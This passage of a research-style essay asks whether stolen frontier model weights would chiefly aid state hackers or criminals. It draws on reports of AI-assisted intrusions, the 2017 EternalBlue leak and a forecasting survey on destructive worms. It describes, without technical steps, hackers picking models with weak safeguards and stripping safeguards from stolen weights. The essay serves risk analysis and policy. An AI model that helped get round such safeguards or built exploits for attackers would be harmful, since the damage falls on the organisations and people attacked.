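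In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. In AISI's network tests, 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus at list prices. At those rates, the planning would have cost about $17 with DeepSeek or $1,190 with Opus. If all 200 targets had needed as much, the totals would have been about $3,300 and $238,000. These estimates are rough, because most targets probably needed far less and Vapor Panda may have used a different DeepSeek model. Even so, one professional hacker with $10,000 could have afforded the DeepSeek campaign.

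DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access through an API, so we can't tell from the model's name whether Vapor Panda ran it privately. A Chinese state group would have less reason to worry about using DeepSeek's API than about using Claude, because the company watching its requests would be Chinese.

Researchers at the Taiwanese company TeamT5 found similar habits in August. They said that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI, and that DeepSeek was popular because it was cheap, fairly capable and had weak safeguards. They had seen no attacks using Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, and thought it cost hackers too much to run (NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*). Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights only weeks earlier, so hackers had little time to adopt it.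 But if cost was the reason, many state hackers would gain little from an even larger stolen model unless someone else supplied the chips to run it.

Some groups combine closed and open models. The security company Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used DeepSeek V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands, in attacks on Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. NDTV reports that a Chinese company of about ten people sold hacking software to at least four groups and used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. One of the company's customers overlaps with a group that the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

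### What governments have warned about

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), the agency's warning of 24 November, covers criminals as well as states. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributes the attacks' low cost to free attack programs "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Open models and illegal resellers are the two substitutes in the second premise. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools they could have had anyway, but faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost.

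CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA adds that the attackers' techniques have not changed. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attackers had hit.

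*FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı* (2026), from the Turkish news outlet Habertürk, describes an alert the FBI issued in November about the program ARTEX. The FBI says criminals and state-backed hackers have both used it since at least August. In one attack, hackers tried to log in to more than 2,250 environments belonging to customers of the software company ConnectWise. Microsoft attributes that attack to another group aligned with China.

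On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers were using AI to carry out several stages of a break-in with little human help. The warning followed intrusions into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and systems at the Agriculture Department. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* cites a New York Times report that officials increasingly suspect Chinese hackers using ARTEX. The US government has not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

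None of these warnings includes a good measure of the increase. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October by the time of its report, but some of that growth may have come from investigators learning what to look for. Infrawatch found such attack programs on 8,105 computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of these computers presumably belong to honest security testers, for whom the programs were originally intended.

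iTnews reports that Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who use other people's tools, and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement. "Skids" is an odd description of a group that, according to CrowdStrike, has targeted governments and other organisations since 2021. But if Nambiar is right that the hackers lack skill, a cheap open model and a free program were enough to make up for it.

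### Whether sophistication still reveals the attacker

Anthropic argues that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) explains that for decades, investigators took complex operations as a sign of a state and crude ones as a sign of amateurs. The activist, criminals and Russian spies in Anthropic's report each attacked many victims in ways that would have required a skilled team a year earlier.

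ARTEX is another example, used by extortion gangs as well as two Chinese espionage groups. Someone also used it against South Korean financial institutions, and CrowdStrike thinks this was probably one person in China with no confirmed link to the state. The FBI says an ARTEX attack on a South Korean financial institution reportedly exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. An investigator who saw only the commands from these attacks would have trouble telling whether a government agency or a lone individual was behind them.

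A Chinese-speaking group in Changsha is even harder to classify as state or criminal. It used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products around the clock, and one project produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. It also collected foreign military and government documents of the kind a state would want. But two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company, and the group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims in China. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but doesn't say which government, if any, ordered it. The students could have been working for a contractor, hoping to impress one, or stealing for themselves.

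Investigators can still identify many attackers from other evidence. Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Russia through its targets, its methods, one operator's language and earlier public reports. The Russian security company Kaspersky concluded that Chinese speakers had attacked schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, based partly on Chinese notes in the attackers' code and the hours when they restarted their server. Sophistication was never a very good guide on its own, since i-Soon worked for Chinese ministries at prices a criminal gang could have matched.

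AI removes some clues to who is behind an attack and adds others. Groups that share a free program no longer leave behind distinctive tools, and a model can write notes in any language to mislead investigators. But hackers who direct AI agents have to give them written instructions. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from Vapor Panda in which the operator told the agents, in Chinese, to look for computers without CrowdStrike's security software.

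The technical quality of an ordinary break-in is therefore now poor evidence of who did it, as Anthropic claims, but the claim would be too strong if applied to attribution in general. Anthropic could also read what the attackers had typed, an advantage most victims lack.

### What these reports would miss

All of this evidence comes from people who saw only part of what was happening. Anthropic sees how hackers use Claude, but not what the same people do with DeepSeek or on their own machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that the best hackers may avoid Claude because Anthropic can see how they use it, so Anthropic's data probably understate what they can do.

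The cases are also a selected sample, since Anthropic says it published the most notable and novel ones and that they are not typical misuse. Attackers who are easy to detect are more likely to appear in any report, and the NCSC says the current attack programs are easy to detect. A hacker who used AI slowly and carefully could be missing from every count in this section.

The companies also benefit from what they report. Anthropic can show that it catches criminals, and that its safeguards matter in a market where Chinese rivals give their models away. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's advice after the Vapor Panda campaign included installing security software such as its own. These incentives are a reason to be careful with the companies' more dramatic claims, such as the figure of 140 compromised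 organisations, but a weaker reason to doubt the overall trend, which British and American agencies have seen in incidents of their own.

None of these reports would show that a state was running stolen weights on its own computers. The developer would receive no requests, and a victim that discovered the intrusion would see the commands but not which model wrote them. Even with transcripts from the attackers, CrowdStrike could not identify the second model that Vapor Panda used, and TeamT5 often has the same problem. Investigators who came across a stolen copy of Claude might record it as an unknown model.

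The silence is better evidence about criminals than about states. A gang with stolen weights would have a strong reason to sell access and would have to advertise to find customers. Security companies watch criminal markets closely and would probably notice an offer of unrestricted Mythos, even if many such offers turned out to be fake. An intelligence service would have no reason to advertise, so the first sign that it had a stolen model would more likely come from a defector, a rival service or a leak.

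## What the 2017 leak of NSA hacking tools shows

The public learned of EternalBlue, one of the most powerful hacking tools of the US National Security Agency (NSA), only because of a leak in April 2017. Within three months, North Korea and Russia had used it in what were plausibly the two most costly cyberattacks on record. Nobody has publicly documented the theft of a frontier model, so this leak is the closest precedent for what happens when others obtain a state's best hacking capability.

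### From a secret tool to two worms

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. It gave the attacker full control of a machine without the victim clicking on anything, which makes it an "elite exploit" in GovAI's terms. Former NSA operators told the New York Times, in an article carried by NZ Herald, that analysts spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the code. Early versions crashed so many computers that staff called the tool EternalBluescreen.

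The NSA used EternalBlue for at least five years. One former employee compared it to "fishing with dynamite", according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald. The Post's sources say some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw EternalBlue exploited, while the Times' sources say the agency never seriously considered it. Keeping the flaw secret left American military computers open to anyone else who found it.

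In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. How the group got them is still unclear. Fortune (2016) reported that investigators soon discounted both a leaker like Edward Snowden and a Russian break-in at the agency's headquarters. Former officials told the Post that the tools were identical to ones taken by Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had allegedly copied almost all of the agency's hacking tools.

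The Shadow Brokers first tried to sell their collection. They asked for $560 million and received bids totaling about $1,000, according to Halstead and Righetti. Bidders didn't know exactly what they would get, and losing bidders would not get their money back. The group never offered EternalBlue for sale.

After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, North Korea's WannaCry began to spread. It was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone directing it. WannaCry locked the files on about 230,000 computers, including many in British hospitals, and demanded a ransom. It would have hit far more if a researcher had not found a way to switch it off after seven hours.

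Russia's worm, NotPetya, followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian companies used. The worm also showed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files, so the demand was probably a disguise. NotPetya spread to foreign companies through their Ukrainian offices and cost FedEx more than $400 million and the drug maker Merck $670 million.

### Two readings of the leak

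Halstead and Righetti think the exploit was by far the hardest part of either worm. The code that locks or wipes files now sells for about $1,000, and the other software was free, so most of the remaining cost was skilled labour. They guess that WannaCry took one to five hackers three to five months, or 3 to 25 person-months. EternalBlue took 12 to 60 person-months if one to five people spent a year on it. The two ranges overlap, and both depend on guesses about team size, so they call the comparison weak evidence.

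The timing is more persuasive. By 9 February 2017, North Korea had a test version of WannaCry that could not spread by itself. Four weeks after the leak, North Korea released a version that could.

The leak may have given North Korea and Russia exploits they could not build. Or they may already have had similar ones but saved them for spying, since using one in a conspicuous attack would lead Microsoft to fix the flaw. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue, so using it carried no such risk.

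Halstead and Righetti are unsure which reading is right. The first seems to fit North Korea better, and the second seems to fit Russia better, which they think could probably build its own elite exploits. The Russian case is also less clear because the hackers started work on NotPetya in December 2016 and may have had the NSA's exploits by February, two months before the public did. NotPetya did not depend entirely on those exploits, since it could spread to updated computers by using a free tool to steal passwords from the memory of infected ones.

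If the first reading is right, stolen weights would help a country like North Korea more than a leading cyber power, because they would allow attacks it cannot mount now. The second reading has a more worrying implication for the leading powers. After the leak, attackers lost little by using up a handful of exploits, but this lasted only a few months. A state with a model that kept finding new flaws could use up its exploits all the time, because it could replace them.

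### Why states used the tools first

States, not criminals, launched the two most damaging attacks in the first months after the Shadow Brokers published working exploits, although the Post had written that "even a novice hacker" could use them to cause damage. The world has more than a million amateur and professional hackers, so at least a few non-state hackers presumably wanted to release such a worm. Halstead and Righetti conclude that most or all of them could not build one in time. Even North Korea's hackers made serious mistakes with WannaCry, whose payment system worked so badly that it collected only about $250,000.

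Criminal gangs may have had the skill to build a worm but not wanted to. A worm spreads beyond its maker's control and attracts the attention of police in many countries, which makes arrest more likely.

An unknown developer released a third worm, EternalRocks, about a month after the leak. It used seven of the NSA's tools, while WannaCry used two, but it did not damage the computers it infected. The developer shut it down within a few weeks, after the press noticed it. Halstead and Righetti treat EternalRocks as further evidence that the exploits were the hard part. It is also evidence that the rest of the work did not require a state. If the developer was a hobbyist, at least one non-state hacker could build a fast-spreading worm in a month and chose not to make it destructive. But nobody knows how many people worked on it or how skilled they were.

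Halstead and Righetti also estimate that a worm based on the leaked tools would have been effective for only about three months, because people were installing Microsoft's fix. Slower attackers could still use EternalBlue against computers that nobody had updated. By 2019, hackers working for Iran, China and Russia had used it, criminals were spreading malware with it, and security staff told the Times they saw it in attacks almost every day. The states' advantage over criminals was therefore partly a head start, which may have lasted about a year.

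All this comes from one leak and three worms, so it is thin evidence for a general rule that states benefit first.

### How far the comparison with model weights holds

An exploit depends on one flaw, or a few, and loses most of its value when the software's owner fixes them. Model weights don't lose their value this way, because the model can look for another flaw after one is fixed. Researchers at CleverHans Lab built an experimental worm that uses a language model to plan a separate attack on each computer, so fixing any single flaw does not stop it.

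Stolen weights also lose value, but more gradually than leaked hacking tools. Defenders can use the same model, or a better one, to find and fix flaws before attackers find them, and open-weight models catch up with the stolen one.

The victim of an exploit may also record the code and reuse it, a risk that worried NSA staff from the start. Unlike EternalBlue, a stolen model never reaches the victim, so a state could use it heavily without giving anyone a copy.

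Hardware is a bigger obstacle to using stolen weights than to using leaked hacking tools. EternalBlue was free to run, while a large model needs data-centre chips, which a gang could afford to rent but most amateurs could not. The CleverHans worm gets some of its computing power from the machines it infects, but an ordinary office computer could not hold a stolen model the size of Kimi K3. However, a security expert told Fortune (2026) that smaller open-weight models are now good enough to direct a worm.

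The most important difference is that a model might supply the skill that hackers lack. The leaked tools did not include a finished worm, and the lone hackers of 2017 apparently could not write the rest themselves. Halstead and Righetti point out that an AI able to develop elite exploits would probably be good at writing worms too, since both depend on general programming ability. If stolen weights became public, criminals might not lag behind states as they did in 2017.

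The ARTEX attacks of autumn 2026 offer some support for this, because states had no obvious head start over criminals in using the program. But most of the attacks were ordinary break-ins, which are much easier than building a worm around a new elite exploit.

### Whether a state could keep stolen weights to itself

Onward leakage is the spread of a capability from a state to people who could not have built or stolen it themselves. The state might lose it to a thief, sell it, or share it with someone who passes it on. A summary of expert discussions by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) raises this concern about model weights, warning that many kinds of actors could adapt a stolen model.

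Governments have a poor record of keeping exploits secret. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained after WannaCry that government exploits had leaked "repeatedly", and cited losses from the CIA as well as the NSA (Fortune (2017)). In February 2026 an American court sentenced Peter Williams, a former executive at the defence contractor L3Harris, to more than seven years in prison. He had sold a Russian broker eight exploits meant only for the US government and its allies, CyberScoop reports. The broker says its customers include the Russian government (Uren (2025)). The US Attorney's Office in Washington said the exploits would have given Russia access to millions of devices (*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*).

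Exploits can also pass from spies to criminals within a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a set of 23 iPhone exploits through three users. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of the set against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it on Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals in China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google doesn't know how the exploits changed hands but suspects a "second hand" market. Some notes in the criminals' own code looked like a language model had written them, so AI may already be helping criminals write the code they need to use leaked exploits.

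By the time criminals got Coruna, it worked only on iPhones that had not been updated since early 2024. If owners sell exploits mainly after the exploits have lost much of their value, a state might likewise part with a stolen model only after stealing or building a better one. By then, criminals might be able to download an equally good model.

A state could also share a stolen model without giving anyone the file. Surveillance companies already do something similar with exploits, charging $100,000 to $800,000 for each device infected while keeping the code. An intelligence agency could run the model on its own server, let contractors send requests to it, and monitor what they asked for. A contractor who used the model to steal for personal profit would leave a record. The agency would probably prefer this to handing out copies, if it had enough chips to serve everyone.

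If the agency shared only access to the model, its own staff could still carry the weights out on a drive. Martin allegedly took classified data from several agencies for years before the FBI caught him, and Williams was a senior manager.

However, the state would not have to keep the stolen weights secret for long. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for more than five years, while the lead from a stolen model might last only six to nine months. If an agency lost such a secret once every five years on average, the chance of losing the weights during those months would be about 10% to 14%. One case cannot establish the true rate, and EternalBlue is famous because it leaked. Still, if developers keep releasing open-weight models, the stolen weights seem more likely to leak after those models have caught up than before.

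An early leak of stolen model weights could be worse than the 2017 leak. The NSA knew which flaw EternalBlue used, so it could warn Microsoft, which released a fix a month before the exploit became public. A state that lost stolen weights would have to admit the theft to warn anyone, and no single fix would make the model harmless. The developer could give more defenders access to its own copy, but they would still have to find and fix flaws one by one while criminals searched for the same ones.

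## Who would cause the most damage

The fourth premise was that the most capable hackers cause the most damage. Whether this is true depends on what counts as damage. Criminals cause most of the losses that victims report each year, but states launched the single attacks with the largest losses on record. States also do most of the strategic harm, such as stealing military secrets or setting up access to a power grid for use in a later war.

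### Yearly losses

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, in just over a million complaints to the FBI, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). About $17.7 billion of that came from fraud, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, which leaves roughly $3.2 billion for everything else, including ransomware. In most fraud, such as fake investments and romance scams, the criminal persuades the victim to hand over the money. But some fraud begins with a break-in, for example when a criminal takes over a company's email account to send false invoices, so the fraud total includes some losses from hacking.

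A better hacking model would therefore give criminals little help with most of this crime, though AI can help them persuade victims. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025 and found 22,364, with losses of almost $893 million (Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026)). That is about 4% of all reported losses. The true share is probably higher, since victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message or faked a voice.

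The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting where about fifty specialists discussed this. Several expected criminals to rely more on deception as AI helped defenders fix their software. One pointed out that criminals already make plenty of money without AI and have little reason to build new tools. The meeting took place before the AI-driven attacks of 2026, so it is a better guide to criminals' motives than to what they can do now.

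North Korea is the main exception to the rule that criminals, rather than states, steal the money. Its hackers stole about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 51% more than the year before and nearly 60% of the world total, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025). The theft from the exchange Bybit made up about 40% of that year's worldwide losses, Fortune (2025) reports. North Korea's total equals a tenth of what Americans reported losing to all internet crime, but nearly two-thirds of the $3.2 billion they lost to internet crime other than fraud. The comparison is loose because North Korea's victims were all over the world.

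In the first half of 2026, thieves carried out more cryptocurrency hacks than in any earlier six months. Most of the increase came from flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. But the total stolen fell below $1 billion, and two April attacks linked to North Korea accounted for much of it, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*. Financial News' *North Korea Is the King of Cryptocurrency Hacking* (2026) puts North Korea's share at about two-thirds. Other attackers, presumably mostly criminals, raised the number of thefts, but North Korea took most of the money, so the fourth premise holds for cryptocurrency hacking even when damage means yearly losses.

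All these figures are weak. The FBI counts only what victims report, and CyberScoop notes that an unknown number never do. Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to measure because the transfers are public, but investigators still have to work out who did it. Financial News' figure for North Korea also leaves out phishing, scams and the wages of North Koreans who get foreign IT jobs under false pretences. Worldwide totals are even vaguer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

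### Organisations that attackers used to ignore

Many organisations with poor security have escaped serious attacks because hackers had better uses for their time. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call them "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, employ few security staff and install updates slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

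This neglect made some sense. There are far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers, partly because people with the right skills can earn a good living legally. An attack also has to bring in enough money to justify the expense and the risk of prison.

AI changes this calculation by replacing much of the labour. Suppose a break-in at a small company earns a criminal $20,000 and one attempt in twenty succeeds, so each attempt is worth $1,000 on average. If an attempt takes a week and the hacker could earn $3,000 elsewhere in that time, the company isn't worth attacking. But if a model does the work for $168, the price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's network test, the same attempt makes an average profit of more than $800. The real profit would be smaller, because someone still has to negotiate with the victim and launder the payment.

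Slow updates are also riskier than they used to be. Surnow reports in *Who Pays?* that the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Most British businesses don't aim to install updates within two weeks, and even a company that took two weeks would now be exposed for most of that time.

Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses, because large companies can afford the best protection and Anthropic gave early access to Mythos mainly to large organisations. Large companies still pay the biggest ransoms. Surnow cites $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026.

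Criminals have more to gain than states do from hacking small, poorly defended firms. A state may use such a firm's computers to disguise its traffic, but it seldom wants anything the firm owns. Attackers don't need a stolen frontier model to break into a company that hasn't installed last year's updates. If AI greatly increases total yearly losses, much of the increase could come from many small attacks that use models anyone can download.

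### The worst single event

Halstead and Righetti estimate that Russia's NotPetya worm cost about $10 billion and North Korea's WannaCry $1 billion to $4 billion. A CISA review of other large incidents put the most expensive, a breach of the US government's personnel office, at $760 million.

The worst single event and the largest yearly losses can have very different causes. The NotPetya attack cost about half as much as Americans reported losing to internet crime in all of 2025. But using the lower figure for WannaCry, the two worms together cost an average of about $650 million a year from 2009 to 2025, less than Americans reported losing to AI-related scams in 2025.

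The NotPetya figure is based mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up losses of $1.8 billion at eight companies and $7.3 billion among those companies' customers. That total may be too high because competitors probably gained some of the lost business, or too low because it leaves out governments and all of Ukraine, where about 75% of the infections occurred. Halstead and Righetti also scaled up a Ukrainian minister's estimate of his country's losses and got a world total of only $2.6 billion.

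Estimates for older worms are even less reliable. Estimates of the SoBig worm's cost given at one congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of the highest figures from that period came from one security company, Mi2g, which did not publish its method and may have profited from the publicity.

Both 2017 worms could have done much more harm. WannaCry's infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours when a researcher stopped it. Ten more hours at that rate would have brought it to 78 million computers and, at a constant cost per computer, $674 billion in damage, but Halstead and Righetti think that figure is far too high. Victims would have disconnected their machines, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. The insurer Lloyd's modelled a similar attack and estimated $85 billion to $193 billion in damage.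 Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case worm in 2017 would have caused roughly $100 billion, and think that much damage would be harder to cause today because security has improved.

### How the GovAI survey worked

Halstead and Righetti ran a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute to estimate how AI would change the risk of such a worm. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700 each. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) responded. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts.

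Respondents read a 16-page summary of the research, which left out the study's own estimates to avoid influencing their answers. They had no chance to discuss those answers with each other. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the study, so they were not entirely independent of it.

The survey asked about the risk first with no further progress in AI, and then in a scenario called Elite Exploit Uplift, in which frontier AI enables 25% of individual professional hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. An elite exploit, such as EternalBlue, has to work against software used on more than 10 million systems. Unless a question specified otherwise, respondents were to assume that the model had open weights and no safeguards.

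The table gives estimates from the authors, the median expert and the median forecaster, in that order, assuming no further progress in AI. The capability columns show the chance that a randomly chosen actor could do the work within a year. The last column shows the chance that at least one actor of that kind, if able to, would release a data-destroying worm in a given year.

| Actor | Could build an elite exploit | Could do the rest of the work | At least one would be willing |
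|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% | 99% / 90% / 99% |
| Individual professionals | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% | 85% / 85% / 99% |
| Criminal gangs and similar groups | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% | 4% / 60% / 90% |
| Second-tier states, such as North Korea | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% | 4% / 57% / 18% |
| Top states, such as Russia | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% | 3% / 35% / 5% |

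Capability rises with each step down the table, while willingness mostly falls. Almost all respondents agreed that individuals cannot build elite exploits and that top states can. They disagreed much more about the actors in between. Some experts gave second-tier states a 1% to 5% chance of building one, and others gave them more than 50%. The expert medians in this table come from four people, so replacing one of them could have changed the medians substantially.

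### What happens when individuals can do it too

A simple calculation shows how much willingness matters. It assumes that the actors it counts can certainly launch a destructive worm, and that the different kinds of actor decide independently. The chance that at least one is willing is then 1 minus the chance that none is. If only states can launch the worm, the paper's figures give 1 − (0.96 × 0.97), or about 7% a year.

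| Who can launch the worm | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| States only | 7% | 72% | 22% |
| States and gangs | 11% | 89% | 92% |
| States and individual professionals | 86% | 96% | 99% |

When only states have the ability, the estimated chance of damage depends almost entirely on whose view of states one accepts. Once individual professionals also have it, every estimate is at least 85%, and the disagreement about states hardly matters. There are perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 such professionals, and any one of them could cause the damage.

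The independence assumption is doubtful because one war could make several states willing at once. In the extreme case, where top states were willing only in years when second-tier states were also willing, the experts' 72% would fall to 57%.

The 85% figure also depends on every professional having the ability, which goes well beyond the survey's scenario. If willing professionals are rare and act independently, an 85% chance that there is at least one implies an average of about two. If AI let only a quarter of professionals build and release the worm, the chance that a willing one was among them would be about 38%. If AI helped that quarter with the exploit but not with the rest of the work, which only 8% of them could do, the chance would be about 4%. But if there are hundreds of willing professionals, and the remaining 15% reflects the authors' doubts about their estimate, the chance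 would stay close to 85%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that their model should probably have included the number of actors separately.

Past worms give some support to the high estimates for individuals. From 1998 to 2005, when computers were much less secure, amateurs and lone professionals launched between four and nine worms with destructive aims. One of these, ILOVEYOU, infected about 50 million computers in 2000, more than 200 times as many as WannaCry. Such attacks became rare after software companies began filtering email and installing updates automatically. However, only four of the 17 major worms in the dataset Halstead and Righetti use damaged data, and two of those were WannaCry and NotPetya. Most of the earlier worms caused disruption by clogging networks, so they are weaker evidence that individuals would destroy files.

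The survey figures also allow a rough estimate of how much stolen weights would add to the risk. Top states can already build such worms, so a stolen model would barely change the risk from them. If a stolen model made second-tier states fully capable, the yearly chance of an attack from them would rise from about 1% to 4% on the authors' figures and from 12% to 18% on the forecasters'. On the experts' figures it would rise from 8% to 57%, because the experts think these states are quite willing to attack but rate their capability much lower than the other two groups do. Unless the experts are right, an unrestricted model would be much more dangerous in the hands of thousands of individuals than in the hands of one more government.

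### Why states hold back, and when they might not

A state that releases a destructive worm risks retaliation and damage to itself and its allies. NotPetya damaged Russian companies, which may be one reason Russia hasn't released another worm since. States also have a better use for elite exploits in spying, which other governments largely tolerate. Using an exploit in a worm reveals it to everyone. If a government wants to destroy something, bombs and missiles are often more effective.

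These reasons are weaker in wartime. Russia released NotPetya during its conflict with Ukraine, and a government already at war has less to fear from sanctions. Forecasting platforms put the chance of a war between top cyber states at 0.4% to 4% a year. Halstead and Righetti assume a 20% to 50% chance that such a war would involve a destructive worm, so the chance of a worm from such a war is 0.1% to 2% a year. This estimate covers only wars between top cyber states, so it excludes another attack like NotPetya.

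Sanctions can also make a government less cautious. North Korea is already heavily sanctioned, needs money and has few internet-connected systems that a worm could damage. But WannaCry earned it almost nothing compared with targeted thefts such as the one from Bybit, so it has little financial reason to release another worm.

A state can also do far more damage than it intended. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread to other countries. The researcher who stopped WannaCry suspects that it escaped before its makers had finished it. AI might prevent some coding mistakes, but that could also remove weaknesses like the one that let him stop WannaCry.

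A stolen model that quickly replaced used-up exploits would weaken only one of a state's reasons for restraint. The state would still have to worry about retaliation and damage to its own economy.

Estimates of willingness vary the most for criminal gangs, from 4% to 90%. Gangs have reasons to avoid attention. A Ukrainian gang built the Conficker worm in 2008 and infected about 10 million computers, but it never used them for a major attack because the worm had become too well known. Even Russia, which rarely prosecutes hackers who attack foreigners, arrested members of the DarkSide gang after its attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic dispute. A gang would also have to negotiate with thousands of victims instead of a few rich ones. Terrorists, whom the study puts in the same class, would have less to lose, but none is known to have released a major worm.

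### How much damage the survey predicted

Halstead and Righetti combined capability and willingness with damage of $1 billion to $150 billion per worm. In their model, Elite Exploit Uplift adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected cost of the first major worm.

Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. In the uplift scenario, the median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, 3.5 times the expert estimate without uplift. The median forecaster gave 15%, three times the forecaster estimate without uplift. Uplift raised the expected damage from all such worms that year from about $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median forecaster.

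Halstead and Righetti consider the starting figures of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible because they are about ten times what past attacks suggest. The increase deserves more weight than the totals, because experts and forecasters both expected the risk to grow about three- to fivefold. But that estimate is still a small group's judgement about a hypothetical event, and its members will never learn how accurate they were.

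The scenario has become more plausible since the survey. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in the early 2030s and the median forecaster around 2030, but Halstead and Righetti now call those forecasts conservative. When Anthropic had models write attacks for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Halstead and Righetti knew of no Mythos exploit that met all their criteria for an elite one, but they thought an unrestricted, open-weight model at its level might bring about the scenario. The open-weight GLM-5.3 has since nearly matched Mythos on ExploitBench, though this doesn't show that a quarter of professional hackers could build elite exploits with it.

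### Safeguards and early access for defenders

The survey also compared unrestricted open-weight release with two other policies. Under one, companies would keep the weights private and train the models to refuse requests for exploits. Under the other, four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers would get an unrestricted model four months before its weights became public. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but answers varied widely and some respondents expected little effect.

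Respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop individuals, since more skilled attackers could get round them. This matters because individuals are the actors most likely to release a worm if they can. But many respondents worried that a sophisticated group would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service. A single theft could then give individuals the ability the safeguards were meant to deny them. The policy respondents were judging assumed only SL2 protection, which is not meant to stop a criminal syndicate.

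Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took around 100 days to install a fix. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of widely used software now do so within two weeks to three months. On those figures, four months would give most users time to install fixes for flaws found in the first few weeks, but not for those found near the end. Poorly defended organisations would probably still be exposed. Some respondents also argued that publishing the weights afterwards would cancel much of the benefit.

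Events in 2026 resembled this policy. Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners had a head start of about the same length before GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but there were many more partners than in the survey's version of the policy.

AI companies could also reduce the risk in the longer run by helping developers find flaws in software before releasing it. Halstead and Righetti expect defenders to start benefiting from this after 6 to 12 months, as new products replace old ones. They think a more capable model is most dangerous in its first three months, when attackers can already use it but many users have not yet installed the fixes it makes possible.

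### Where another risk model disagrees

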